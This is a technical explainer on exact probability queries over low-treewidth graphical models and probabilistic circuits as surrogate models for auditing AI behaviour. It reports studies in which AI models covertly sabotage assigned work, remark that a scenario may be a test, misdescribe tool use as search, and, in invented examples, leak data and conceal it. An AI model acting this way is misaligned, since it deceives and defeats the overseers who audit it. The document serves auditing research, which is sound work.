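# Exact probability queries on low-treewidth models of AI behaviour

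## The audit question and the models that can answer it

An exact probability query calculates how likely an event is under a probabilistic model, without random sampling or approximation. For most models with many variables, this calculation would take impractically long. It becomes fast when the variables depend on one another in a sparse, nearly tree-like pattern. Treewidth measures how far the pattern is from a tree. Models of this kind have long been used in genetics, image analysis and speech recognition. The proposal for AI safety is to fit one to the recorded behaviour of an AI system and query the fitted model, known as a surrogate model, instead of the system itself.

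*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the auditor's work as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards. A developer's claim that its system rarely does something harmful is a claim about a probability. To check it, the auditor has to find that probability, and usually several others.

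### What an auditor asks

One experiment on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is small enough to work through by hand. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran the model 20 times in the same simulated job, as a research agent on a project it had objected to. Another language model labelled the outcome of each run. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs, and in 12 runs it wrote that the scenario might be a test.

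| | Covert sabotage | No covert sabotage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced suspicion of a test | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Did not | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The harmful act occurs in 11 of 20 runs, or 55%. This is the answer to a marginal query, which asks for the probability of some variables' values with all the other variables summed out. Here, the summing adds 7 and 4 to get 11, which discards the information about suspicion.

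How often does the act occur when the model suspects a test? In 7 of 12 runs, or 58%. That is a conditional query, the probability of one event given that another has occurred. An auditor may also ask what was probably present when the harm happened, which turns the condition round: suspicion was present in 7 of the 11 sabotaged runs, or 64%. The two conditional probabilities are easy to confuse, and Bayes' rule connects them:

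P(suspicion | sabotage) = P(sabotage | suspicion) × P(suspicion) / P(sabotage) = (7/12 × 12/20) / (11/20) = 7/11

The 64% is only four percentage points above the 60% of all runs in which the model voiced suspicion. Lynch and colleagues call differences this small weak evidence either way.

Conditional queries matter most where an overall rate hides its own explanation. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a series of conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing harm. They count a run as resolved if it ends either in the harmful act or in a refusal, and they split the usual harm rate in two:

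P(harm) = P(resolved) × P(harm | resolved)

In the simulated agent environments, low harm rates came mostly from runs that never reached a resolution. Someone who saw only the low rate might have thought the model was refusing.

With two facts and 20 runs, counting is enough. Real questions tend to condition on several facts at once, and each added condition leaves fewer runs to count. Rare acts are also hard to count. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. These limits explain the interest in a model that could supply probabilities for combinations seen too rarely to count.

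### Probabilities of what, exactly?

What such a model has to describe is the system's behaviour distribution: the probabilities of everything the system may do, given a stated distribution of inputs. If D(c) is the probability of input c, and P(x | c) is the probability that the system responds to c with behaviour x, then

P(x) = Σ D(c) × P(x | c), summed over all inputs c.

Both the inputs and the system's choice of output can be random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) isolate the randomness in the output by repeating the same request many times. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it sampled tokens at random, as it ordinarily does, 74% produced at least one harmful answer within 10,000 tries,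 so a test that tries each request only once would miss most of the requests that can produce one.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used the opposite arrangement in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They removed the randomness from the outputs, so that all the variation came from the prompts, and their estimates for the same model changed substantially from one prompt distribution to another. They conclude that the probability is a property of the model together with the prompt distribution. A claim such as "this model misbehaves once in ten thousand prompts" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt distribution. They also warn against reading their figures, which come from artificially generated prompts, as rates to expect in deployment.

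The specification also includes the system's environment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a candidate model write the next reply. They tracked several behaviours, including "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attributed most of this gap, and of their other large errors, to differences between the simulated and real environments, and less to the change in the mix of conversations. A surrogate model fitted to those simulated replies would have had the same twentyfold error, even if its probabilities were calculated exactly.

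### Many small tables in place of one

The most direct way to prepare for any query is to write down the probability of every possible outcome. For n yes-or-no variables, that table has 2^n entries. Twenty variables need about a million, thirty over a billion, and a hundred about 10^30. Large tables are hard to store and also hard to fill in, because a million recorded runs would leave nearly all of a billion cells empty.

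Graphical models avoid the big table by using conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of X: P(x | y, z) = P(x | z). Each such independence lets the modeller drop variables from a table.

Consider an invented coding agent and five yes-or-no facts about each run:

- W: the agent can write to production files
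- C: the task conflicts with an objection the agent has raised
- S: the agent voices suspicion of a test
- H: the agent does something harmful
- D: the agent's final report flags a problem

The full table has 32 entries. Suppose, though, that an analyst is willing to write

P(W, C, S, H, D) = P(W) × P(C) × P(S | C) × P(H | W, C) × P(D | H).

This takes only 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 10 numbers. For the last factor, for instance, we assume that once we know whether harm occurred, the other three facts add no information about whether the report flags a problem. A model in this form is a Bayesian network. In its graph, each variable has arrows coming from its parents, which are the variables its table conditions on, and the arrows never form a loop. If each of n yes-or-no variables has at most k parents, the network needs at most n × 2^k numbers. Thirty variables with at most two parents each therefore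 need at most 120 numbers, compared with the billion above.

To see the queries at work, let W hold in half of all runs and C in a tenth. Let the probability of harm be 20% when both hold, 1% with write access alone, 2% with the conflict alone, and zero with neither. The tables for S and D sum to one and drop out, which leaves

P(H) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 + 0 = 0.0155.

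So the agent does harm in 1.55% of all runs and in 2.9% of runs with write access. Given that harm occurred, the probability that a conflict was present is 0.011 / 0.0155, or 71%, although only 10% of runs contain one, so working backward from harm does yield a clue here. All three answers come from the same few numbers.

Sometimes no direction suggests itself. Two tools may tend to turn up in the same runs without either use leading to the other. A Markov random field handles this with undirected links, and Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, give the general form:

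p(x) = (1/Z) × Π ψ_B(x_B)

Each ψ_B is a table of non-negative numbers over a small group of variables B, with larger numbers for combinations of values that occur together more readily. A variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours in the graph. The table entries need not be probabilities, so the constant Z rescales their product to make the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. Computing the probability of even a single outcome therefore requires Z, which is itself a sum over every outcome. In a Bayesian network, Z equals 1 because the tables already hold conditional probabilities.

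Small tables solve the storage problem, but a marginal query on thirty variables can still require a sum over up to a billion combinations unless the sum is rearranged. The standard method sums out one variable at a time, and each removal creates a new table over that variable's remaining neighbours. Treewidth measures how large those tables must become under the best order of removal, or, loosely, how many variables must be handled at once. A chain has low treewidth, while a large square grid has high treewidth even though each variable in it is connected to at most four others. Peyrard and colleagues therefore advise checking the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer, and stress that the number of variables is not the limiting factor.

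### Three ways to be wrong

An exact answer is exact about the fitted model. How far it is from the truth about the AI system is another matter, and it helps to write the distance out. Let P(E) be the true probability of some event E under the behaviour distribution. Let Q*(E) be its probability under the model that the chosen graph and fitting method would yield from unlimited data, Q(E) its probability under the model fitted to the data at hand, and r the number in the auditor's report. Then

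|r − P(E)| ≤ |r − Q(E)| + |Q(E) − Q*(E)| + |Q*(E) − P(E)|.

The terms on the right are, in order, computation error, estimation error and structural error. Exact inference calculates a probability under a model with no sampling or approximation error, so it reduces the computation error to zero, apart from rounding, but does not change the other two.

Computation error arises when a model is too complex for exact calculation and the analyst uses random simulation from it or a simpler model instead. Peyrard and colleagues describe simulation as providing "an approximate answer to an exact problem", and the simpler model as providing "an exact answer to an approximate problem". They are referring to replacing one graphical model with another, but replacing a language model with a surrogate involves the same trade-off on a larger scale, since the approximation is in the choice of model rather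 than the arithmetic.

Estimation error comes from limited data. Lynch and colleagues used Wilson's method to put 95% confidence intervals around their rates. When the runs are split by suspicion, the same method gives roughly 32% to 81% for the group with 7 sabotaged runs out of 12, and 22% to 78% for the group with 4 out of 8. More runs would narrow both intervals, and the desired precision can be chosen in advance. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor for AI agents that learns a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor keeps collecting traces of the agent's behaviour until the chain meets a chosen error bound with a chosen level of confidence.

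That guarantee, however, assumes that there is an unknown true chain to compare the learned chain with. If an agent's next step depends on something it read twenty steps earlier, and the recorded state does not include it, further traces only bring the learned chain closer to the wrong model. This is structural error, which more data cannot remove. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model GPT2-large failed to capture how the continuation depends on the text before it. A hidden Markov model's only memory of the past is an unseen state with finitely many values. One can still compute exactly how likely a continuation is after a given opening under that model, but the result is a poor guide to GPT2-large.

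A structural error can also make some queries wrong while leaving others correct, which makes it hard to notice. Suppose the invented coding agent flags problems more readily when it suspects a test. The network has no link from S to D, so it will still give the right overall rate at which harmful runs are flagged. But it will give the wrong rate for harmful runs in which the agent did not suspect a test, and an auditor would probably care more about that rate.

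The obvious remedy is to add the link, but the table for D then has four rows to fill instead of two, from the same data, and adding enough links will also raise the treewidth. It also isn't always clear that a link belongs. For example, the twenty Gemini runs are too few to tell whether a model with a link between suspicion and sabotage is better than one without it. The model without the link would give 55% in both cases, while the model with it would give 58% and 50%.

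### Where the proposal stands

No established audit regime relies on exact inference. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations. In its account of the code, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and studies of how much an AI system helps people to do harm as examples. Bayesian networks already appear in work on AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to model scenarios in which people misuse AI for cyberattacks, with variables that represent steps in a scenario rather than entries in a log of what an AI system did.

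The nearest existing practice is the formal verification of AI agents, surveyed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026). Most work in that field checks whether a plan satisfies a rule, which gives a yes-or-no answer. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 13 express their rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Only ProbGuard has a probabilistic basis, which the survey describes as a gap because language models are themselves random. These proportions are rough, because when the team repeated its search as a check, it found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed. One of them describes AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process (a Markov chain with choices of action) from an agent's behaviour while the agent runs, and computes probabilities from it.

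Dantas and colleagues also found no approach that is sound, complete, scalable and semantically grounded while keeping the agent useful. Low-treewidth surrogates have not achieved this yet either. They are a proposal that draws on the agent work just described, the older theory of graphical models, and research on probabilistic circuits, which are networks of weighted sums and products built so that certain queries have exact answers. ProbGuard and AgentGuard cover the simplest case, in which a short list of states represents everything the agent might be doing.

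## How low treewidth makes exact queries cheap

How low treewidth reduces computation is easiest to see in a chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it. The example here is a second invented agent, which reads documents and can send files. Four yes-or-no facts describe each of its runs. The letters for these facts do not carry over from the coding agent.

- U: the run contains untrusted content, such as a web page written by a stranger
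- T: the agent calls a privileged tool
- D: data leaks
- H: the agent conceals the leak

Suppose that an analyst has fitted these tables to the agent's logs:

| Fact | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| U | 0.1 |
| T | 0.4 if U holds, 0.2 if not |
| D | 0.05 if T holds, 0.001 if not |
| H | 0.298 if D holds, 0 if not |

The whole model is then P(U, T, D, H) = P(U) × P(T | U) × P(D | T) × P(H | D).

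### Summing out one variable at a time

How often does the agent conceal a leak? The blunt method lists all eight combinations of U, T and D, multiplies four numbers for each, and adds up the results. For a chain of 200 variables the list would have 2^199 rows. Variable elimination avoids the list by using the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). Only two of the four tables mention U, so the sum over U needs only those two, and the sums over T and D are just as local:

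P(T) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22

P(D) = 0.22 × 0.05 + 0.78 × 0.001 = 0.01178

P(H) = 0.01178 × 0.298 = 0.00351

Under this model, data leaks in about 1.2% of runs, and the agent conceals a leak in 0.35%. A chain of 200 variables would need 199 short lines like these.

A conditional query takes two such calculations and a division. To find how often untrusted content was present when the agent concealed a leak, hold U and H at "yes" and sum out the other two. With untrusted content, the probability of a leak is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0206, so

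P(U, H) = 0.1 × 0.0206 × 0.298 = 0.000614

P(U | H) = 0.000614 / 0.00351 = 0.175.

Untrusted content makes a concealed leak more likely, but fewer than one in five concealed leaks occur in runs with untrusted content. An auditor who tested only those runs would miss the circumstances in which most concealed leaks occur.

The same step works on any graph. To remove a variable X, we multiply all the tables that mention X, sum the product over X's values, and replace those tables with the result. The new table covers every variable that was a neighbour of X. In the graph, X disappears and its neighbours all become linked to one another. Peyrard and colleagues call the new links fill-in edges, and each one can make a later table larger.

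The order in which the analyst sums out variables never changes the answer, but it can greatly change the amount of work. Suppose the type of task influences thirty yes-or-no behaviours, and the model has no other links. If the analyst sums out the behaviours first, each has only the task type as a neighbour, so no table covers more than two variables. Summing out the task type first makes all thirty behaviours neighbours of each other and produces a table with over a billion entries.

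Peyrard and colleagues give a less artificial example, a pest spreading among crop fields. Each field's state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states one time step earlier. Removing the variables one time step at a time creates tables over at most one more variable than there are fields, while removing them one field at a time creates tables that grow with the number of time steps. For ten fields over a thousand steps, only the first order is feasible. Exact queries on a long agent log should likewise take little computation, as long as few facts carry over from each step to the next.

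### What the width costs

Each order of removal has a largest neighbour count, which is the most neighbours that any variable has when it is removed. The treewidth w is the smallest value of this count over all orders. A chain has treewidth 1, as does any other tree with at least one link, because there is always a variable with only one neighbour to remove next. If all n variables are linked to one another, the treewidth is n − 1. A rectangular grid has a treewidth equal to its shorter side, so exact queries are easier on a long, narrow strip than on a large square.

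The cost follows directly. Suppose each variable has at most k values. Removing a variable with d neighbours means filling in a table over d + 1 variables, which has at most k^(d+1) entries. In the best order d never exceeds w, and there are at most n removals, so the total is about

n × k^(w+1).

This bound leaves out the few multiplications needed for each entry and slightly overstates the work for the last few removals, when few variables remain. De Campos (2010), in *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks*, derives the same bound but writes the exponent as w, because at that point in the paper he uses w for the number of variables in the largest table.

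For 200 yes-or-no variables, the formula gives:

| Treewidth | Table entries | Time at a billion entries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 410,000 | under a millisecond |
| 30 | about 4 × 10^11 | about seven minutes |
| 60 | about 5 × 10^20 | about 15,000 years |

The full joint table would have about 10^60 entries. Doubling the number of variables only doubles the total computation, but when each variable has two values, adding just one to the width also doubles it. At width 10, giving each variable ten values instead of two raises the total from 410,000 to 2 × 10^13.

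Elimination can run out of memory before it runs out of time. At width 30, the largest table has about two billion entries, or 17 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Peyrard and colleagues tested plain elimination on some 1,300 benchmark problems, mostly from computer vision, with a limit of one hour and four gigabytes of memory for each. The task was to find the most probable state, which uses the same tables. Elimination ran out of memory on 83% of the problems, though it was the fastest of three methods on one small family of them.

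### The junction tree

Plain elimination has to start again for each new query. An auditor usually has a list of queries, and the junction tree method reuses work across them. The method has four steps.

The first step is to moralise the network, which means linking the parents of each variable to one another and dropping the directions of all arrows. The parents need links because the child's table includes all of them. The result is the moral graph. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) defines the treewidth of a Bayesian network as the treewidth of its moral graph.

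The next step is triangulation, which adds edges until every loop of four or more variables has an edge between two variables that aren't adjacent in the loop. One way to triangulate is to follow an elimination order on the graph, without doing any arithmetic, and keep all the fill-in edges.

The third step builds the tree. Its nodes are groups of variables, namely the largest sets in which every variable is linked to every other. Joining the groups that share the most variables, without making a loop, gives a tree decomposition. To count as one, a tree of groups must meet three conditions:

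- Every variable is in at least one group.
- Any two linked variables appear together in at least one group.
- If two groups contain the same variable, every group on the path between them contains it too.

The width of a tree decomposition is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions. This definition is equivalent to the one based on removal orders. Subtracting one is a convention that gives trees a treewidth of 1.

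The variables that two neighbouring groups share form a separator. Once their values are known, the variables on one side of the tree are independent of those on the other. The third condition ensures that a variable in one group but not in the separator does not appear in any group on the other side, so the method can sum it out locally without introducing error.

The last step assigns each original table to one group that contains all its variables, then passes messages along the tree. A message from group i to group j is a small table over their separator. The algorithm computes it by multiplying the tables in group i by the messages from i's other neighbours, then summing out every variable outside the separator. Messages travel inward from the ends of the tree to a chosen group, then back outward. After both passes, multiplying a group's tables by all its incoming messages gives the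 joint probability of each combination of values in that group and any evidence the auditor has entered.

In the example, the groups are {U, T}, {T, D} and {D, H}, with T and D as separators. Left to right, the messages are the distributions of T and D already calculated. To condition on a concealed leak, keep only the "yes" column of the table for H and pass messages from right to left. The message to {T, D} is 0.298 if D holds and 0 if not. The message to {U, T} is 0.05 × 0.298 = 0.0149 if T holds and 0.001 × 0.298 = 0.000298 if not. Multiplying by the tables in {U, T} gives the probability of each combination together with a concealed leak:

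| | Tool called | Tool not called | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | 0.000596 | 0.000018 | 0.000614 |
| No untrusted content | 0.002682 | 0.000215 | 0.002897 |
| Total | 0.003278 | 0.000233 | 0.003510 |

The grand total is again P(H), up to rounding. Every group in the tree must give the same total, so comparing them is a useful check on software. Dividing by P(H) gives 0.175 for untrusted content, as before, and 0.934 for the privileged tool. The agent calls that tool in 22% of all runs but in 93% of those with a concealed leak, so a call to it is much better evidence of a concealed leak than untrusted content is.

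Two passes take roughly twice as much computation as one elimination, and they give the marginal probability of every variable in the model. With 200 variables, they replace 200 separate eliminations. A joint query about variables in different groups, such as U and H, takes another pass with one of them entered as evidence.

Software for this old method is still improving. *Probabilistic Inference in the Era of Tensor Networks and Differential Programming* (2024) recasts junction tree calculations as operations on networks of multidimensional arrays. Its library can then use methods from quantum computing to choose the order of the sums, and run the sums on graphics processors.

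### What one more link does

Suppose the analyst suspects that some untrusted content contains instructions to hide the leak, and adds an arrow from U to H. The table for H now has one row for each combination of D and U, which makes four rows instead of two. Moralising links U and D because both are parents of H.

The moral graph now consists of two triangles, U–T–D and U–D–H, that share the side U–D. Its groups are {U, T, D} and {U, D, H}, and its treewidth has risen from 1 to 2. No other grouping can lower it, because variables that are all linked to one another must appear together in some group. The treewidth would be 2 even without the moral link, because the new arrow closes a loop of four variables and triangulation would have to add a link across it.

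The change is trivial in a model this small, where tables grow from four entries to eight. But by the same reasoning, a variable with p parents makes the treewidth at least p. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) says that people who build these networks commonly limit the number of parents as a rule of thumb. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee low treewidth. A 60-by-60 grid has treewidth at least 60, even though no variable in it needs more than two parents.

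### Finding a good order

All this assumes that we have a good order of removal. Finding the best order is NP-hard, and so is finding the treewidth, so no fast method can do either for every graph unless P = NP. Bonnet (2024), in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound*, proved that even getting within a factor of 1.00005 of the treewidth is NP-hard. He also showed that computing it exactly takes time exponential in the number of variables if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions.

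The best exact algorithm of this kind that Bonnet lists takes about 1.7347^n steps for n variables, or 10^48 for 200 variables. Other algorithms are fast when the treewidth is small. One runs in time linear in the number of variables and exponential only in the treewidth, and it guarantees a width at most twice the minimum. Doubling the width still adds a lot of computation, because it roughly squares the size of the tables.

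In practice, analysts use simple greedy rules to choose the order in which to remove variables. At each step, min-degree removes the variable with the fewest neighbours, and min-fill removes the one whose removal adds the fewest links. Under either rule, the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is removed is an upper bound on the treewidth. *A Complete Anytime Algorithm for Treewidth* (2012) reports that such bounds have no guarantee and can be far too high, but that min-fill did better than min-degree and one other rule. Peyrard and colleagues also got their best single-pass results from min-fill. None of the single-pass rules took more than 0.37 seconds on their benchmarks. Repeating min-fill with random tie-breaking for up to three minutes improved the bounds only slightly. *SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings* (2026) uses min-fill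 to set the starting upper bound in a solver that then searches for the exact treewidth.

A poor elimination order makes inference take more time and memory, but the answers are still exact. An auditor can therefore run min-fill before doing any inference to get an upper limit on the work required. If min-fill gives a width of 12 for 200 yes-or-no variables, exact answers need at most about 1.6 million table entries, whatever the true treewidth is. If it gives a width of 60, a better order may exist, unless the graph contains something that rules it out, such as 61 variables all linked to one another.

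### Is low treewidth necessary?

Low treewidth is sufficient for fast exact answers. A 2008 theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, no other property of the graph can take its place. A 2010 theorem puts a stronger limit on algorithms that accept every network, but leaves open whether a specialised algorithm could exploit some other property.

Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) studied models with yes-or-no variables in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*. They proved that, for any sequence of graphs with growing treewidth, the running time of any algorithm that computes the rescaling constant Z for whatever tables one puts on those graphs must grow faster than any polynomial in the treewidth. This holds even for the easiest graphs at each treewidth.

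The proof starts from planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines. Computing Z on these graphs is already hard, because the tables can encode an NP-complete problem. A minor of a graph is what remains after deleting variables or links, or merging linked variables. Every planar graph is a minor of a square grid that is not much larger, and every graph of high enough treewidth has a large grid as a minor. Tables can imitate each of these operations. For example, a table filled with ones cancels a link, and a table that is zero unless two variables agree merges them. A fast algorithm for any family of high-treewidth graphs would therefore also solve the hard planar problems.

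The argument assumed that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. It also assumed the grid-minor hypothesis, that a graph must contain a g × g grid as a minor once its treewidth exceeds some polynomial in g. In 2008 the best known threshold was exponential. *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (Chekuri and Chuzhoy, 2013) proved a polynomial one, so the hypothesis is now a theorem. The exponent was originally 98, and *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem* (Hajiaghayi, 2026) reduced it to 6, apart from logarithmic factors.

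Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave a sharper version that depends on this exponent. If the threshold grows as g^r and the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the running time at treewidth w is at least 2^(c × w^(1/2r)) for some constant c. With Hajiaghayi's value of r, the exponent in this bound grows as w^(1/12), apart from logarithmic factors. For planar graphs it grows as the square root of w, and the proof doesn't need the grid-minor result. Both bounds are weak compared with the junction tree's 2^w. The general theorem rules out a polynomial-time method as treewidth grows, but w^(1/12) is only about 1.4 at width 60, so the theorem does not show that any particular model of that width is intractable.

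Kwisthout and colleagues proved a lower bound much closer to the junction tree algorithm's running time. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they showed that no algorithm accepting arbitrary Bayesian networks can have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than w / log w, where w is the treewidth. Their proof turns a constraint satisfaction problem into a network with almost the same treewidth, in which a certain event has a probability above zero only if the problem has a solution. The bound therefore applies even to deciding whether an event is possible. However, the proof relies on letting variables have any number of values. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already objected to the earlier theorem behind it for this reason, since most models in use have variables with few values. This leaves only a weak bound for yes-or-no variables.

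*Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives evidence, based on a conjecture, that deterministic algorithms for exact inference also need memory exponential in the treewidth.

Some high-treewidth models are still easy to query exactly. Both theorems concern algorithms that must work for any tables, and the tables in a particular model may make the calculation much simpler. Suppose an alarm sounds if any of 60 independent checks fails. Moralising links all 60 checks and the alarm, so the treewidth is 60, yet the probability that the alarm stays silent is the product of the 60 probabilities that each check passes. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, also notes that the 2010 result does not rule out special-purpose algorithms that exploit a particular property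 of the network, such as how its arrows are arranged. When the treewidth is high, it is therefore worth checking the tables before giving up on an exact answer.

### A query that can stay hard at low width

Auditors may also want the most probable explanation of a harmful event. If the explanation covers every unobserved variable, elimination can find it by taking the maximum at each step instead of the sum. In the example, the most probable explanation of a concealed leak is that the agent called the privileged tool in a run with no untrusted content, which accounts for 0.002682 / 0.00351, or 76%, of cases.

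It is often more natural to ask for the most likely values of just a few variables, summing out the rest. This is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) problem, and its answer can differ from the values those variables take in the most likely full story, which covers every variable. Suppose that 40% of leaks go through email, always in the same way, and 60% go through file sharing, in three equally common ways. The most likely full story involves email, with a probability of 40%, because each file-sharing story has a probability of only 20%. But the most likely channel is file sharing, at 60%.

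MAP is harder because sums and maxima cannot be swapped. All the sums must come first, which can rule out every elimination order that keeps the tables small. In a hidden Markov model, for example, an unseen state produces a visible output at each step. Finding the most likely sequence of hidden states for a known sequence of outputs is easy, because no variables need to be summed out. Finding the most likely sequence of outputs requires summing out all the hidden states first. This links all the outputs, so the resulting table covers the whole sequence, even though the model has treewidth 1.

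A better algorithm would not remove the difficulty in general. De Campos proved that MAP is NP-hard for yes-or-no variables at treewidth 2, and for trees as simple as a hidden Markov model with a bounded number of values per variable. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011) showed that even rough approximation is NP-hard on polytrees, which are networks with no loops once the arrows lose their directions. But that proof lets the number of values grow with the problem. When both the treewidth and the number of values are bounded, de Campos gives a method that gets within any chosen error of the optimum, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the inverse of that error. And an auditor who wants to explain a harm with only ten yes-or-no variables can try all 1,024 combinations, using one fast exact query for each.

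## Probabilistic circuits and the queries they answer exactly

Treewidth depends only on which variables are linked, so a model can have high treewidth and still be easy to query because of its tables, as with the alarm with 60 checks. A probabilistic circuit describes the calculation itself, as a network of additions and multiplications that outputs the probability of a case. Its size is the number of connections in it, and the computing time for the most common queries is proportional to that size.

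### Sums, products and inputs

Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, builds circuits from three kinds of node:

- An input node outputs the probability of a value, usually of a single variable.
- A product node multiplies its inputs.
- A sum node multiplies each input by a non-negative weight and adds the results.

The document-reading agent gives a small example. Leave out concealment and keep three facts: untrusted content (U), a call to the privileged tool (T) and a data leak (D). A circuit can split on the tool call first. One sum node at the top has two inputs, each a product of three input nodes:

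P(U, T, D) = 0.22 × [T = yes] × a(U) × b(D) + 0.78 × [T = no] × a′(U) × b′(D)

A bracket is an input node that outputs 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The remaining numbers follow from the agent's original tables by Bayes' rule:

| | Tool called | Tool not called |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Probability of untrusted content | 0.182 | 0.077 |
| Probability of a leak | 0.05 | 0.001 |

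To find how often data leaks, set the nodes for D to their values for "yes" and every node for U and T to 1. One pass from the inputs to the top gives

0.22 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 + 0.78 × 1 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.01178,

the same answer as variable elimination. An input node becomes 1 because the probabilities of all its variable's values add up to 1. What needs explaining is why it's enough to do the summing at the inputs, when the query asks for a sum over whole cases.

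Two structural properties make this work. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs to each product node share no variables. A sum over U then affects only one factor of the product. A circuit is smooth if the inputs to each sum node all cover the same variables.

Without decomposability, setting inputs to 1 can give the wrong total. Suppose a product node multiplies two input nodes for D, and each gives 0.5 to both values. The product is 0.25 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", a total of 0.5, but setting both inputs to 1 gives 1. The same shortcut can fail without smoothness. Suppose a sum node adds 0.5 × [U = yes] and 0.5 × [D = yes]. Its outputs over the four combinations of U and D total 2, but the shortcut again gives 1. Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property", and it is the easier of the two to restore, by adding the missing variables to each input.

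Computing a conditional probability takes two passes through the circuit and one division. Peharz also shows how to build a new circuit for the conditional distribution by changing the sum weights. Given a leak, the weight of the tool branch becomes 0.22 × 0.05 / 0.01178 = 0.934, and the other weight becomes 0.066. An auditor with many queries about leaks can then run them all on the new circuit.

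### Determinism and the vtree

Finding the most probable complete case requires a third property, determinism. A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete case, at most one input to each sum node is non-zero. The example is deterministic because the agent either called the tool or did not. Each sum can therefore be replaced by a maximum. For a leak, the most probable case in the tool branch has probability 0.22 × 0.818 × 0.05 = 0.0090, and the most probable case in the no-tool branch has probability 0.78 × 0.923 × 0.001 = 0.0007. The most probable case overall is a tool call without untrusted content, the same result that elimination gave earlier for concealed leaks.

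Determinism often fails when a sum node represents an unrecorded variable. In the earlier example of leaks through email or file sharing, suppose the log records the channel but not which of the four ways the leak happened. A sum node over the four ways has three non-zero inputs whenever the channel is file sharing. File sharing has a total probability of 60%, but taking maxima instead of sums would select email, at 40%. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) notes that this maximisation is NP-complete for circuits that aren't deterministic.

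Some queries combine two circuits, for example one for the agent and one for a rule it should obey. These queries need structured decomposability, meaning that any two product nodes over the same variables split them in the same way. A vtree records the splits as a fixed binary tree with one variable at each leaf. The example's vtree separates T from the other two variables, then U from D. A circuit that separated T first in one branch and U first in another would lack structured decomposability, but it could still be decomposable, and its marginals would be exact.

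The common vtree makes it possible to multiply two circuits p and q piece by piece. If both split their variables into the same two groups, then

(p₁ × p₂) × (q₁ × q₂) = (p₁ × q₁) × (p₂ × q₂),

where p₁ and q₁ cover the first group. The product on the right is still decomposable. At sum nodes, one multiplies each input of p by each input of q, so the new circuit's size is at most about the product of the two old sizes. Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, proved this. They also proved that without matching splits the task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, even if each circuit is deterministic and has a vtree of its own.

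Identical vtrees are sufficient for two circuits to have a product of manageable size, but they aren't always necessary. *Weighted Model Counting Problems in the Context of LLMs* (Van den Broeck, 2026) describes a newer result for circuits in which each node covers an unbroken stretch of a sequence. Two such circuits with different vtrees still have a product of manageable size if one of the vtrees removes variables one at a time from the end.

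### From a narrow network to a circuit

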